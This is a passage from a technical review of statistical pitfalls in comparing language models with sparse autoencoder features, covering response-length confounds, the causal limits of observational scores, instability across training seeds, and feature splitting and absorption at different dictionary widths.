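The same check is useful when comparing two models. Suppose a feature labeled "step-by-step reasoning" fires on 30% of model A's responses and 15% of model B's. Model A may reason more, or it may just begin more answers with "Let's break this down". The researcher can delete such phrases from A's responses and run the reader model again. If the feature's frequency falls to 15%, the models do differ, but in phrasing, and a hypothesis about reasoning would misdescribe the difference.

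### When one model writes seven times as much

Ma and colleagues avoided most effects of length by cutting every text to 64 tokens. Model comparisons usually keep whole responses, so length is the most likely confound. Kempf and colleagues compared Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with a copy fine-tuned on risky financial advice and found that responses averaged 495.8 tokens for the original and 68.1 for the copy.

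If a feature fires independently on a share *r* of tokens, the probability that it fires at least once in a response of *L* tokens is

$$P = 1 - (1 - r)^L .$$

The table applies this formula to the two mean lengths, with the same rate per token in both models' text.

| Share of tokens on which the feature fires | Short responses (68.1 tokens) | Long responses (495.8 tokens) | Frequency difference |
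|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.7% | 4.8% | 4 points |
| 0.05% | 3.3% | 22.0% | 19 points |
| 0.5% | 28.9% | 91.7% | 63 points |
| 5% | 97.0% | practically 100% | 3 points |

With 1,000 prompts, the 19-point difference in the second row is more than 12 standard errors from zero. Features that fire on roughly one token in 200 have the largest difference, so they would fill the top of the ranking regardless of their labels. Very common features would rank low because they fire on nearly every response from both models.

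Real responses vary in length and real features often fire on several tokens in a row, which makes the effect smaller. If a feature that fires on 0.05% of tokens always does so in runs of five, a run starts on only about one token in 10,000. The frequency difference then falls from 19 points to about 4. The bias therefore varies between features, so no single correction can be subtracted from the whole ranking.

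Kempf and colleagues describe no correction for length in their SAE method. They capped responses at 1,024 new tokens, which is too high a limit to equalize the two models' response lengths. A feature ranking has no entry for length, so a difference in length may appear only as many unrelated features firing more often on the longer text. This may be why the shorter answers appeared only in the results of the method without an SAE.

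The direction of a difference helps to identify this confound. The original model's responses contain about seven times as many tokens, so features have more chances to fire on them. If a feature still fires more often on the fine-tuned model's responses, extra length cannot be the reason. The difference in harmful advice is in this direction. Features that fire more often on the original model's responses need an adjustment for length.

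### Truncation, rates and matching

The simplest adjustment is to truncate every response to the same number of tokens. A 64-token limit would keep only about an eighth of the average long response and would remove any behaviour that comes late, such as Grok-4's habit of ending with an offer of further help. Taking a random 64-token window from each long response would keep some of the later text, but it would compare fragments of long answers with nearly complete short ones.

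A researcher can instead divide the number of tokens on which a feature fires by the total number of tokens. A feature that fires on 0.05% of tokens in both models' text then shows no difference. Averaging activation over tokens, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen do, makes a similar adjustment. The per-token rate uses all the text but discards information about how firings are spread over responses, so 100 firings in one response count the same as one firing in each of 100 responses.

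A rate per token can also mislead. Suppose both models end every response with the same offer of help, and a feature fires once on each offer. Its rate is 1.5% in one model's 68-token responses and 0.2% in the other's 496-token responses. The feature looks seven times as common in the first model, although both models always make the offer. Per-response frequency is a better measure for features that occur once per response, while per-token rates suit features that can occur anywhere in the text.

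Matching compares only responses of similar length. The researcher might keep only the prompts on which the two models' responses differ in length by less than 20%. This leaves whole responses intact, but it discards most of the data when one model writes seven times as much as the other. If 80 of 1,000 prompts remain, the standard error for a feature that fires on 10% of responses rises from 1.3 percentage points to 4.7. The remaining prompts are also unusual, because on them the terse model wrote a lot or the wordy one wrote little. Many may be requests for a single fact, and results from those do not extend to requests for advice.

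A regression that includes length as a variable keeps every prompt. But when the two models' answers hardly overlap in length, there are few answers of similar length to compare, so the result depends on an assumption about how a feature's frequency changes with length.

All these adjustments for length can remove the difference the researcher wants to find. Suppose a feature for safety warnings fires at the same rate per token in both models' text, but appears in 10% of the fine-tuned model's short responses and 54% of the other model's long ones. A person asking the fine-tuned model for advice is much less likely to see a warning. The unadjusted frequencies are correct for a claim about what users receive, but the rate per token is better for a claim that the model has become less inclined to warn people, apart from writing less. In either case, the difference in length is worth reporting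 separately, and measuring it doesn't require an SAE.

### What observation leaves open

A feature may have no influence on the behaviour it accompanies, even when its label is right and length plays no part. Guo and colleagues proved that no score calculated from a model's activations and outputs on ordinary prompts can determine, in general, what happens when someone changes a feature.

In a small example adapted from earlier work, two features always have the same activation, but the model's output depends only on the second. Any score computed from activations and outputs is therefore the same for both features. More prompts of the same kind would not help, because none would activate one feature without the other. Switching off each feature in turn reveals the difference, since the output changes only when the second is off.

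The general proof builds two models that look identical on the observed data. Let *F*(**x**) be the output for the activation **x**, and let **x**₁ be one observed activation. Choose a vector **v** at right angles to every difference between observed activations, and define

$$G(\mathbf{x}) = F(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{v} \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}_1).$$

The added term is zero for every observed activation, so *F* and *G* have the same outputs, correlations, rank tests and regression coefficients. If an intervention adds a vector **u** to the activation, the output of *G* changes by **v** · **u** more than the output of *F*. Unless **u** is a linear combination of the differences between observed activations, the researcher can choose **v** to make this extra change any size, positive or negative, so the scores don't determine even whether the intervention raises or lowers the output.

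The proof treats *F* as unknown, so *G* remains a possible alternative. Someone with access to the model's weights can distinguish *F* from *G* by calculating the gradient, which measures how quickly the output responds to a small change in each part of the activation.

In the experiments, a median of more than 99.9% of each steering vector lay outside the observed differences. This was almost inevitable because Guo and colleagues analysed groups of at most 11 prompts. Eleven activations can vary in at most ten independent directions, while each token's activation has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. With a larger sample, much less of each vector might lie outside the observed differences.

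Guo and colleagues also tested predictions against real interventions in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They switched off one feature at a time and recorded whether the probability of the correct answer rose or fell. Predictions from gradients had the right sign in 91% to 97% of the cases with any effect, depending on the model. Predictions from a linear probe, made by regressing the output on the feature's strength and multiplying the slope by the amount removed, had the right sign in 17% to 35% of cases.

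The second range is below the 50% expected by chance mainly because the probe read only the last token of the prompt. If a feature fired only on earlier tokens, the probe predicted no change, which Guo and colleagues counted as a wrong sign. Their probes that averaged over all the tokens agreed in sign with the gradient-based estimates in roughly 46% to 84% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average. That comparison uses estimated effects instead of measured ones, but it suggests that a better probe would get more signs right but still be unreliable.

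The choice of score also affected which features looked worth changing. For each task, Guo and colleagues selected sets of up to ten features by several methods and switched each set off on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by gradient changed the answer's probability more than sets chosen by a Mann-Whitney test in all 28 combinations of model and task, and more than sets chosen by the difference between class averages in 24 of them. However, when Guo and colleagues added five times a feature's maximum activation, the gradient's predictions were off by more than half for most of the features they had selected with their main discovery score.

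### Claims that need an intervention

The claim that Grok-4 asks for clarification more often than GPT-5 is about what the two models write, so testing it requires new prompts and an accurate count, but no intervention. The feature that suggested the claim belongs to Llama 3.3 70B, the model used to read their responses. Switching off that feature could show how Llama's output depends on it, but not why Grok-4 asks questions.

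A claim that a feature produces a behaviour does require an intervention on the model that shows the behaviour. Ma and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, amplifying three of the top-ranked features in Gemma-3-12B. If the features drove useful reasoning, scores on difficult questions might have risen. On a mathematics competition, accuracy was 26.7% without amplification and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with each of the three features amplified. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it was 37.9% without amplification and 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% with it. Ma and colleagues give this result little weight, and they would have given an improvement little weight too. An intervention can show that a feature has an effect without showing that its label is correct. For example, amplifying a feature for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" and then check its work, even if the feature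 represented only the word.

The two versions of Qwen answered the same prompts, and one is a fine-tuned copy of the other, so the fine-tuning must have caused any real difference between them. The comparison doesn't show which aspect of the training data was responsible. The copy's short answers might come from the risky financial advice or from the brevity of the training examples. A researcher could find out by fine-tuning another copy of the original model on equally brief but sound advice and checking whether its answers also become shorter.

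## What changes when the SAE is retrained with another seed

The tests described so far all treat the SAE as fixed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. With 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the SAEs had 30% of their features in common. A researcher who repeats a model comparison on the same responses, using an SAE trained with another seed, may therefore get a different ranked list.

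### Matching features between two SAEs

Feature numbering is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose paired features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder directions, which determine when a feature fires. A feature counts as shared if both runs give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

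A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so two shared features can still differ noticeably. But random directions would almost never come that close. In 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2's activations, the best match for a given feature among 32,768 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.15.

Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, shared 42% of their features. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. Some of these unshared features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it fired. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

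Earlier studies had reported more agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) found similar features across seeds when SAEs learned to reconstruct activations, though not when they learned only to reproduce the model's output. Paulo and Belrose attribute the higher agreement in earlier work partly to smaller dictionaries and partly to the use of ReLU SAEs, which rely on the penalty λ to keep most features inactive. A TopK SAE instead keeps only the *k* strongest features active on each token. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even when both types had the same number of active features.

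### How often each feature reappears

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and *k* = 64. For each feature *i* in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. If $X_i$ of *N* SAEs do, the estimated probability that the feature reappears is

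$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{N}.$$

The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Many reappeared in almost every SAE, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappears at most 5% of the time.

They then switched off random sets of stable features, and sets of unstable features four times as large because unstable features fire less often. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions much more. The labels also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable labels and 32% of the stable ones. GPT-5, given only the labels, sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

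Although unstable features rarely reappear individually, together they occupy much the same part of the activation space in every SAE. In a three-dimensional space, for example, one SAE might represent activations in a plane with features pointing north and east, and another with features pointing northeast and southeast. The directions differ, but both pairs cover the same plane. In GPT-2, the main directions of one SAE's unstable features accounted for another SAE's unstable features nearly as well as for its own.

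To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features, of which 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A shared plane can therefore produce unstable features, though this does not prove that all unstable features in real models arise this way.

### Sparsity, training data and width

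The next table gives the results for several types of SAE with 16,384 features on the same layer of GPT-2. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
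| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

The ReLU SAE is the most stable but reconstructs activations the worst. Among the TopK SAEs, a higher *k* improves reconstruction but lowers stability.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a much steeper drop at high *k*. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with three seeds at each of three values of *k*, using 8,192 features and a billion training tokens. They counted a feature as stable if it had a match in both other SAEs. The stable share was 64.2% at *k* = 64, 55.7% at 128 and 3.4% at 256. At the highest *k*, 69% of the features never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

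When Gerasimov and colleagues lengthened training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off at about 8%.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. For a variant of TopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features also found in the reference rose from 2.2% to 16.9% and then 28.9%. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 47%. Yet the TopK variant trained on 5 million tokens preserved Gemma's predictions almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has learned the same features.

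These figures measure the effect of data and are probably weak evidence about the effect of the seed. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same number in both SAEs. That would almost never happen if the SAEs had independent starting points, so they probably shared one.

The evidence on whether wider dictionaries are less stable is mixed. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matched 91.8% of features across seeds in SAEs with 512 features, 87.0% with 4,096 and 54.5% with 32,768, although the widest SAE also had more active features per token. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, and found that only about 22,000 of one transcoder's million features were stable across seeds. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, quadrupling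 the width to 65,536 lowered the stable share from 68% to 51% in one layer of Gemma-2-2B but raised it from 34% to 39% in one layer of GPT-2.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

These studies use different rules for deciding that a feature is the same in two SAEs, and the choice of rule alone can greatly change the result. Suppose every feature in an SAE has an 80% chance of a match in any other SAE.

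| Rule | Share of features that would count |
|---|---|
| A match in one other SAE | 80% |
| A match in both of two others, as in Lim and colleagues | 64% |
| A match in at least 95% of 95 others, as in Gerasimov and colleagues | practically 0% |

The similarity threshold matters as much. For one Qwen3-8B SAE trained on 50 million tokens, Ghosh and colleagues found that 73% of features were shared with the reference at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. Paulo and Belrose's rule is stricter than one based on decoder directions alone because it also requires the encoder directions to match.

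Some papers report the average similarity between features and their best matches instead of the share of features that pass a threshold. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) calculates both, along with the share under Paulo and Belrose's rule. Converting an average into a share, or the reverse, requires the full distribution of similarities. If every feature's best match has a similarity of 0.75, all the features pass a threshold of 0.7. If half have a similarity of 1 and half have 0.5, the average is still 0.75, but only half pass.

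Matching features one-to-one with the Hungarian algorithm gave almost the same set of matched features as Gerasimov and colleagues' method, which lets several features share the same match.

Most of these seed comparisons also kept the training data in the same order. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes SAEs easier to match, so SAEs that differ in both seed and data order might agree less.

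### Predicting stability from one SAE

Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues tried to predict a feature's stability from a single SAE. They used six statistics, including how often the feature fires, how strongly it fires and how much the reconstruction worsens without it. The best single predictor was neighbor crowding, the average similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbors in the same SAE.

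With all six statistics, the predictor separated stable from unstable features with a ROC-AUC of 0.869, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Crowding alone reached 0.816, and firing frequency alone 0.610. Crowded features were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected them to be less stable, because an SAE could place directions in a dense region in many ways.

The test left out features that had a match in only one of the two other SAEs, which are probably the hardest to classify. A predictor trained on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 it scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing, but Lim and colleagues raised the score to 0.772 by rescaling the statistics to GPT-2's own averages and spreads. Someone with only one SAE could use such a predictor to flag doubtful features in a ranking, but its accuracy on a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B is unknown.

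### What a p-value leaves out

P-values, held-out checks and bootstrap inclusion rates from one SAE hold only for that SAE's features. The same limit applies to statistics designed for comparing SAEs. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) derive confidence intervals for the disagreement between trained SAEs by resampling documents, and they state that the results are conditional on those SAEs.

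Suppose every SAE has some feature for offers of further help, but these features fire on slightly different responses. The difference between models A and B then varies from one SAE to the next. If its variance due to prompts is $\sigma^2_{prompt}/n$ and its variance between seeds is $\sigma^2_{seed}$, the average over *S* SAEs, all run on the same *n* prompts, has a variance of roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{prompt}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{seed}}{S}.$$

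In the earlier paired example, 1,000 prompts gave a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. If the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, the total standard error with one SAE is 2.2 points. Ten times as many prompts would reduce it only to 2.0, while four more SAEs would reduce it to 1.3.

Variation between seeds also creates a second winner's curse. Among the many possible features for the same behaviour, the top-ranked ones tend to have boundaries that happen to give a large difference. That difference will also appear on held-out prompts, because it is a real property of the feature, but the corresponding feature in another SAE will usually show a smaller one.

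### Whether top-ranked features are more stable

If top-ranked features were no more stable than average, a 30% share would mean that only 60 of the top 200 had counterparts in another SAE. The number is probably higher, because a ranking by raw difference favors features that fire often, which tend to be more stable. In Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, stable features fired on 0.44% of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18%. Paulo and Belrose also found that the most frequently firing features tended to be shared by all nine of their SAEs.

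However, the relationship with frequency is loose. Paulo and Belrose found many unshared features that fired more often than shared ones, and frequency was a weak predictor in Lim and colleagues' test.

A feature's subject may be a better guide to its stability. Differences such as asking for clarification or offering help usually involve whole phrases, which are more typical of stable features. Differences in punctuation or formatting may be harder to reproduce in single features, since Gerasimov and colleagues found such triggers among the unstable ones. With another seed, for example, Kempf and colleagues might have found different features for the pipe and hyphen characters in Gemini's tables.

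No published study appears to have ranked the differences between two language models using SAEs from several seeds and then compared the rankings. The nearest case is *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), which used SAEs to sort sentences of a model's reasoning into categories. It retrained one SAE with five seeds and matched 93.3% of the features on average, with a threshold of 0.7. But that SAE had only 15 features, so the result is weak evidence about a dictionary of 65,536.

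### Ranking with several SAEs

A researcher could check the effect of the seed on a model comparison as follows:

1. Train, say, five SAEs with different seeds on the same layer of the reader model, and run both models' responses through all of them.
2. Rank the features in each SAE, using one significance threshold for all five.
3. Match the top features across SAEs and put the matched ones into groups.
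4. For each group, report how many SAEs contain a member above the threshold, and the range of frequency differences.
5. Write a hypothesis for each group and test it on held-out responses, with a judge that does not use an SAE.

Testing the features of all five SAEs raises the significance threshold only slightly. Five dictionaries of 65,536 features give 327,680 tests, and for a feature that fires on 10% of responses, the Bonferroni threshold rises from 6.6 to 7.0 percentage points. A permutation test would probably raise it less, because many features in the five SAEs are near-copies of one another. In each permutation, the researcher would swap the model labels in the same way for all five SAEs and record the largest difference across all their features.

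For step 3, decoder similarity is the easier method because it requires no text, but it only works for SAEs on the same layer of the same model. It can also mislead. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or have directions at right angles and always fire together. They measure similarity of firing by

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{E[h_j h_k]}{\sqrt{E[h_j^2]\,E[h_k^2]}},$$

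where $h_j$ and $h_k$ are the two features' activations on the same text.

The two kinds of similarity often agree. Lim and colleagues found that the activations of stable features and their decoder matches had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, compared with at most 0.03 for the next-closest features.

A match in direction is weaker evidence when the claim is about what a feature does inside a model. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from a vision model and then, separately, removed its match from another seed's SAE. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. At the layer where the removal takes place, the squared error relative to the first feature's contribution is

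$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where *c* is the decoder similarity, *ρ* the similarity of firing and *r* the ratio of the two features' overall strengths. The limit of one half corresponds to a squared error of 0.25. If *c* is 0.7, two features that fire in exactly the same way and equally strongly have an error of 0.6 and miss the limit easily.

For comparing texts, matching features by the responses they fire on is more direct, and it also works when the SAEs belong to different reader models. If the researcher records only whether a feature fires, an ordinary correlation is safer than the formula for *ρ*<sub>*jk*</sub>, because the formula gives a score of 0.5 to two unrelated features that each fire on half of all responses, even though their correlation is zero.

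The researcher should also match features on text other than the responses being compared. Suppose two features each fire on 60% of model A's responses and 10% of model B's, but are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation across the combined responses is 0.27, only because both fire more often on A's.

One-to-one matching misses a feature that another SAE splits into several. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use optimal transport, which can spread one feature's weight over several features in the other dictionary. Their method is better than a list of matched pairs for reporting on groups of features.

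The held-out test in step 5 is still necessary when all five SAEs agree. If model A happened to write code more often in this sample, all five SAEs would show the difference because they process the same responses. The main benefit of using more SAEs is missing fewer concepts. If a concept has a 30% chance of getting its own feature in any one SAE, the chance that at least one of five has a feature for it is 83%.

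### Training SAEs to agree

Some researchers change the training so that different seeds give more similar features. Archetypal SAEs, developed for vision models, tie each feature's direction to examples in the training data. Gerasimov and colleagues tried them on text but could not get competitive reconstructions. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the apparent stability of archetypal SAEs to a shared starting point, citing separate work by the same researchers. The paper's own method changes how the encoder and decoder relate, and it raised the average similarity of features across seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

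Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often and briefly trained a new SAE from them. The new SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed the activations about as well. It scored slightly better on two of four benchmarks and slightly worse on the other two.

Stability alone does not make a dictionary better for comparing models. Training twice with the same seed gives perfect agreement, and giving every run the same starting point is close to reusing a seed. A pooled SAE also drops rare features that appeared with only a few seeds, and one of those might have revealed an unusual difference between the models.

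### When one useful dictionary is enough

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up activations in practice, but that researchers should not regard them as a complete list of what the model uses. That is enough for comparing texts, because different divisions can lead to the same hypothesis. For example, one SAE might have a feature for tables, while another has separate features for pipe characters and column headings. Either could lead a researcher to hypothesize that model A uses more tables. Once the researcher has confirmed this hypothesis on held-out responses without using an SAE, the claim no longer depends on the seed.

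This defence does not cover claims about the dictionary itself, such as which feature ranks first or how many features differ. Carlson's 106 significant features in the inflation experiment are specific to the SAE he used, and an SAE trained with another seed could give a different number for the same 758 texts. The rise in mentions of pent-up demand, which hand coding also found, does not depend on the SAE.

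## What changes when the SAE is made wider

A p-value is also conditional on the dictionary width. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) provides SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, including SAEs of seven widths for layer 12 of the 2B model, from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features. A researcher could run the same responses through all seven and get seven different rankings.

Some of the difference between the narrowest and widest of these SAEs may come from training rather than width. The narrowest was trained on 4 billion tokens, or about 244,000 per feature, and the widest on 16 billion, or about 15,000 per feature. The rest were trained on 8 billion.

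### More tests

A wider SAE has more features to test, but the Bonferroni cut-off rises slowly because the probability of a chance difference falls quickly as the difference gets larger. Going from 16,384 to 1,048,576 tests raises the cut-off from about 4.7 to 5.5 standard errors. For a feature that fires on 10% of 1,000 responses per model, the required difference rises from 6.3 to 7.3 percentage points. Collecting 37% more responses would bring it back to 6.3.

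The real penalty for widening the SAE is probably smaller, because many features in a wide dictionary fire too rarely to pass. If a feature fires on 25 of the 2,000 responses and all 25 come from model A, its p-value is about 0.00000006, just above the Bonferroni threshold for the widest SAE. The researcher can therefore drop every feature with 25 or fewer firings in total before testing. This doesn't bias the test, because the total is counted without regard to which model wrote each response. If 100,000 features remain, the cut-off falls to 5.0 standard errors.

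### Feature splitting

A wider dictionary also changes the features themselves through feature splitting, in which several narrow features replace a broad one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 features. One feature fired on a lowercase "l" and another on an uppercase "L", but no single feature covered tokens starting with the letter. A classifier that used both features recognised the letter clearly better than one that used either alone.

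Chanin and colleagues do not consider this kind of splitting a serious problem for interpretation, because both parts are easy to identify. It does more harm in a ranking, because each part may show only some of the difference between the models. Suppose a feature fires on 16% of model A's responses and 4% of model B's, with 1,000 responses per model. The 12-point difference is about 9 standard errors. The table shows what happens if a wider SAE splits the feature evenly.

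| Number of parts | Firing rates of each part | Difference | Standard errors | Passes at 16,384 features (4.7) | Passes at 1,048,576 features (5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% and 16% | 12 points | 8.9 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 2% and 8% | 6 points | 6.2 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1.3% and 5.3% | 4 points | 5.0 | yes | no |
| 4 | 1% and 4% | 3 points | 4.3 | no | no |

When the feature splits into four parts, the difference for each part falls below both cut-offs, so the extra tests are not the main cause of the loss. In the widest dictionary, the unsplit feature would pass almost every time, while each of the four parts would pass only about 12% of the time. Bringing the difference for each part back to 8.9 standard errors would take more than four times as many responses.

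A ranking without a significance test has the same weakness. Jiang and colleagues kept only features with a difference above 3 points, so each of the four parts would have about an even chance of being dropped.

The calculation assumes that each response activates only one of the parts, that every part accounts for an equal share of each model's firings, and that the two sets of responses are separate samples. Real splits may reduce statistical reliability less than this calculation suggests. For example, almost every long response contains both an uppercase and a lowercase L, so separate features for the two would each fire on nearly as many responses as a single feature for the letter.

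Widening the SAE reduces power when a difference is spread over a broad concept, but increases it when the difference lies in one narrow part. Suppose three of the four parts fire on 1% of both models' responses, and the fourth fires on 1% of B's and 13% of A's. The whole difference is then in the fourth part, where there is less noise, so it measures 10.5 standard errors instead of the original feature's 8.9.

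### Absorption

Chanin and colleagues also found features that did not fire on some tokens they would be expected to fire on. One fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", which had its own feature. The "short" feature pointed only slightly in the direction that represents starting with S, but it fired about five times as strongly as the general feature usually did, so it contributed about as much in that direction. Switching it off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When the researchers first removed the part of the feature that pointed in the S direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. They call this "feature absorption" because the specific feature has absorbed the general one.

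Training favors absorption because it lets the SAE use one fewer active feature. *C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) shows this for both common ways of keeping features inactive. Suppose the general part of an activation has strength 3 and the specific part, at right angles to it, has strength 4. If the penalty is the sum of activations, two separate features give a penalty of 3 + 4 = 7. One feature pointing in the combined direction gives a penalty of √(3² + 4²) = 5 and reconstructs the activation equally well. In a TopK SAE, which limits the number of active features, replacing two features with one allows another to be active.

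Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. It was more common with 65,536 features than with 16,384, and more common when fewer features were active per token.

Absorption can make a comparison between models misleading. Suppose two models each end 40% of their responses with an offer of help. A general feature detects these offers, except those worded "Let me know if", which have their own feature. Model A uses that wording for three-quarters of its offers and model B for one-quarter. The general feature then fires on 10% of A's responses and 30% of B's, a difference of about 11 standard errors. Someone relying on the feature's label would conclude that B offers help more often, although both models offer it equally often.

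Keeping each feature's maximum activation over all tokens partly protects against this mistake, since the general feature may still fire elsewhere in the offer. A judge that checks new responses for offers of help, without using the SAE, would also expose it.

### Sensitivity at 65,000 and 1 million features

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured such gaps without needing a label for each feature. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that activate it. Their test has four steps:

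1. Collect 15 short passages on which the feature fires, including the ten with the strongest activations.
2. Show them to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask for ten new texts with the same properties.
3. Run the new texts through the reader model and the SAE.
4. Calculate the share of new texts on which the feature fires.

They applied this to 29 Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, starting from 2,500 features per SAE. Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in the SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with 1 million. At any given width, average sensitivity was higher when more features were active per token.

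These averages describe only some of the 2,500 features. Tian and colleagues excluded features that fired too rarely to provide 15 passages, and those that often stopped firing when the passage was cut to about ten tokens on either side. On average, 1,144 features per SAE remained at the smaller width and 485 at the larger. The second filter may remove features that depend on a longer context, possibly including some that respond to the tone or structure of a whole answer. The decline persisted when the researchers changed the strictness of this filter and when they weighted the features so that every SAE had the same mix of rare and common ones.

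Low sensitivity might also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To check, annotators compared 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature with passages that did activate it, without knowing whether the text they were judging had activated the feature. They rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the activating passages, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature.

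A fall from 0.93 to 0.86 would have little effect on a comparison if it affected both models' text equally. The 12-point difference would shrink to about 11 points, and from 8.9 to 8.6 standard errors. But an average can hide individual features that miss many similar texts. In one SAE with 1 million features, 82 of 1,347 features with highly rated labels fired on at most half of the similar texts. These misses distort a comparison most when they occur with one model's wording but not the other's.

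Sensitivity doesn't measure splitting, because the test compares new texts with the feature's own examples. A feature for a lowercase "l" could have a perfect score of 1 even if it never activates on an uppercase "L".

### What a narrow SAE misses

A narrow SAE avoids some splitting, but it can also hide differences by combining several topics in one feature. Suppose it has one feature for mathematics, which fires on 20% of each model's responses. Model A writes about algebra in 15% of its responses and geometry in 5%, while model B does the reverse. The mathematics feature shows no difference between the models, but separate features for algebra and geometry would each differ by 10 points, or 7.5 standard errors.

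The narrow SAE may also have no feature for the concept. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by adding features from a wider SAE to a narrower one. The reconstruction improves when an added feature brings new information, and usually gets worse when the feature only duplicates what the narrower SAE already has.

One comparison used two SAEs for GPT-2, one with 768 features and one with 1,536. In the wider SAE, 657 features had no close match in the narrower one, and adding them to the narrower one reduced its reconstruction error by almost 10%. The training seed probably explains little of this mismatch, because 94% of features had a close match when SAEs of the same width were compared. One of the unmatched features fired on the phrase "make sure". If two models differed mainly in how often they told users to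 make sure of something, the narrower SAE might not show the difference.

Leask and colleagues also found that features in wide SAEs often combine several concepts. They trained a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people and Germany, among others. These parts are approximate, because the second SAE explained only about 55% of the variation in the directions.

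Combined features can make a hypothesis too narrow. In a simplified example from Leask and colleagues, a small SAE has three features for colors and three for shapes, while a larger one has nine features for combinations such as "blue square". If model A mentions blue objects more often, the larger SAE spreads the difference over three features. A researcher who sees only "blue square" near the top may report a preference for squares.

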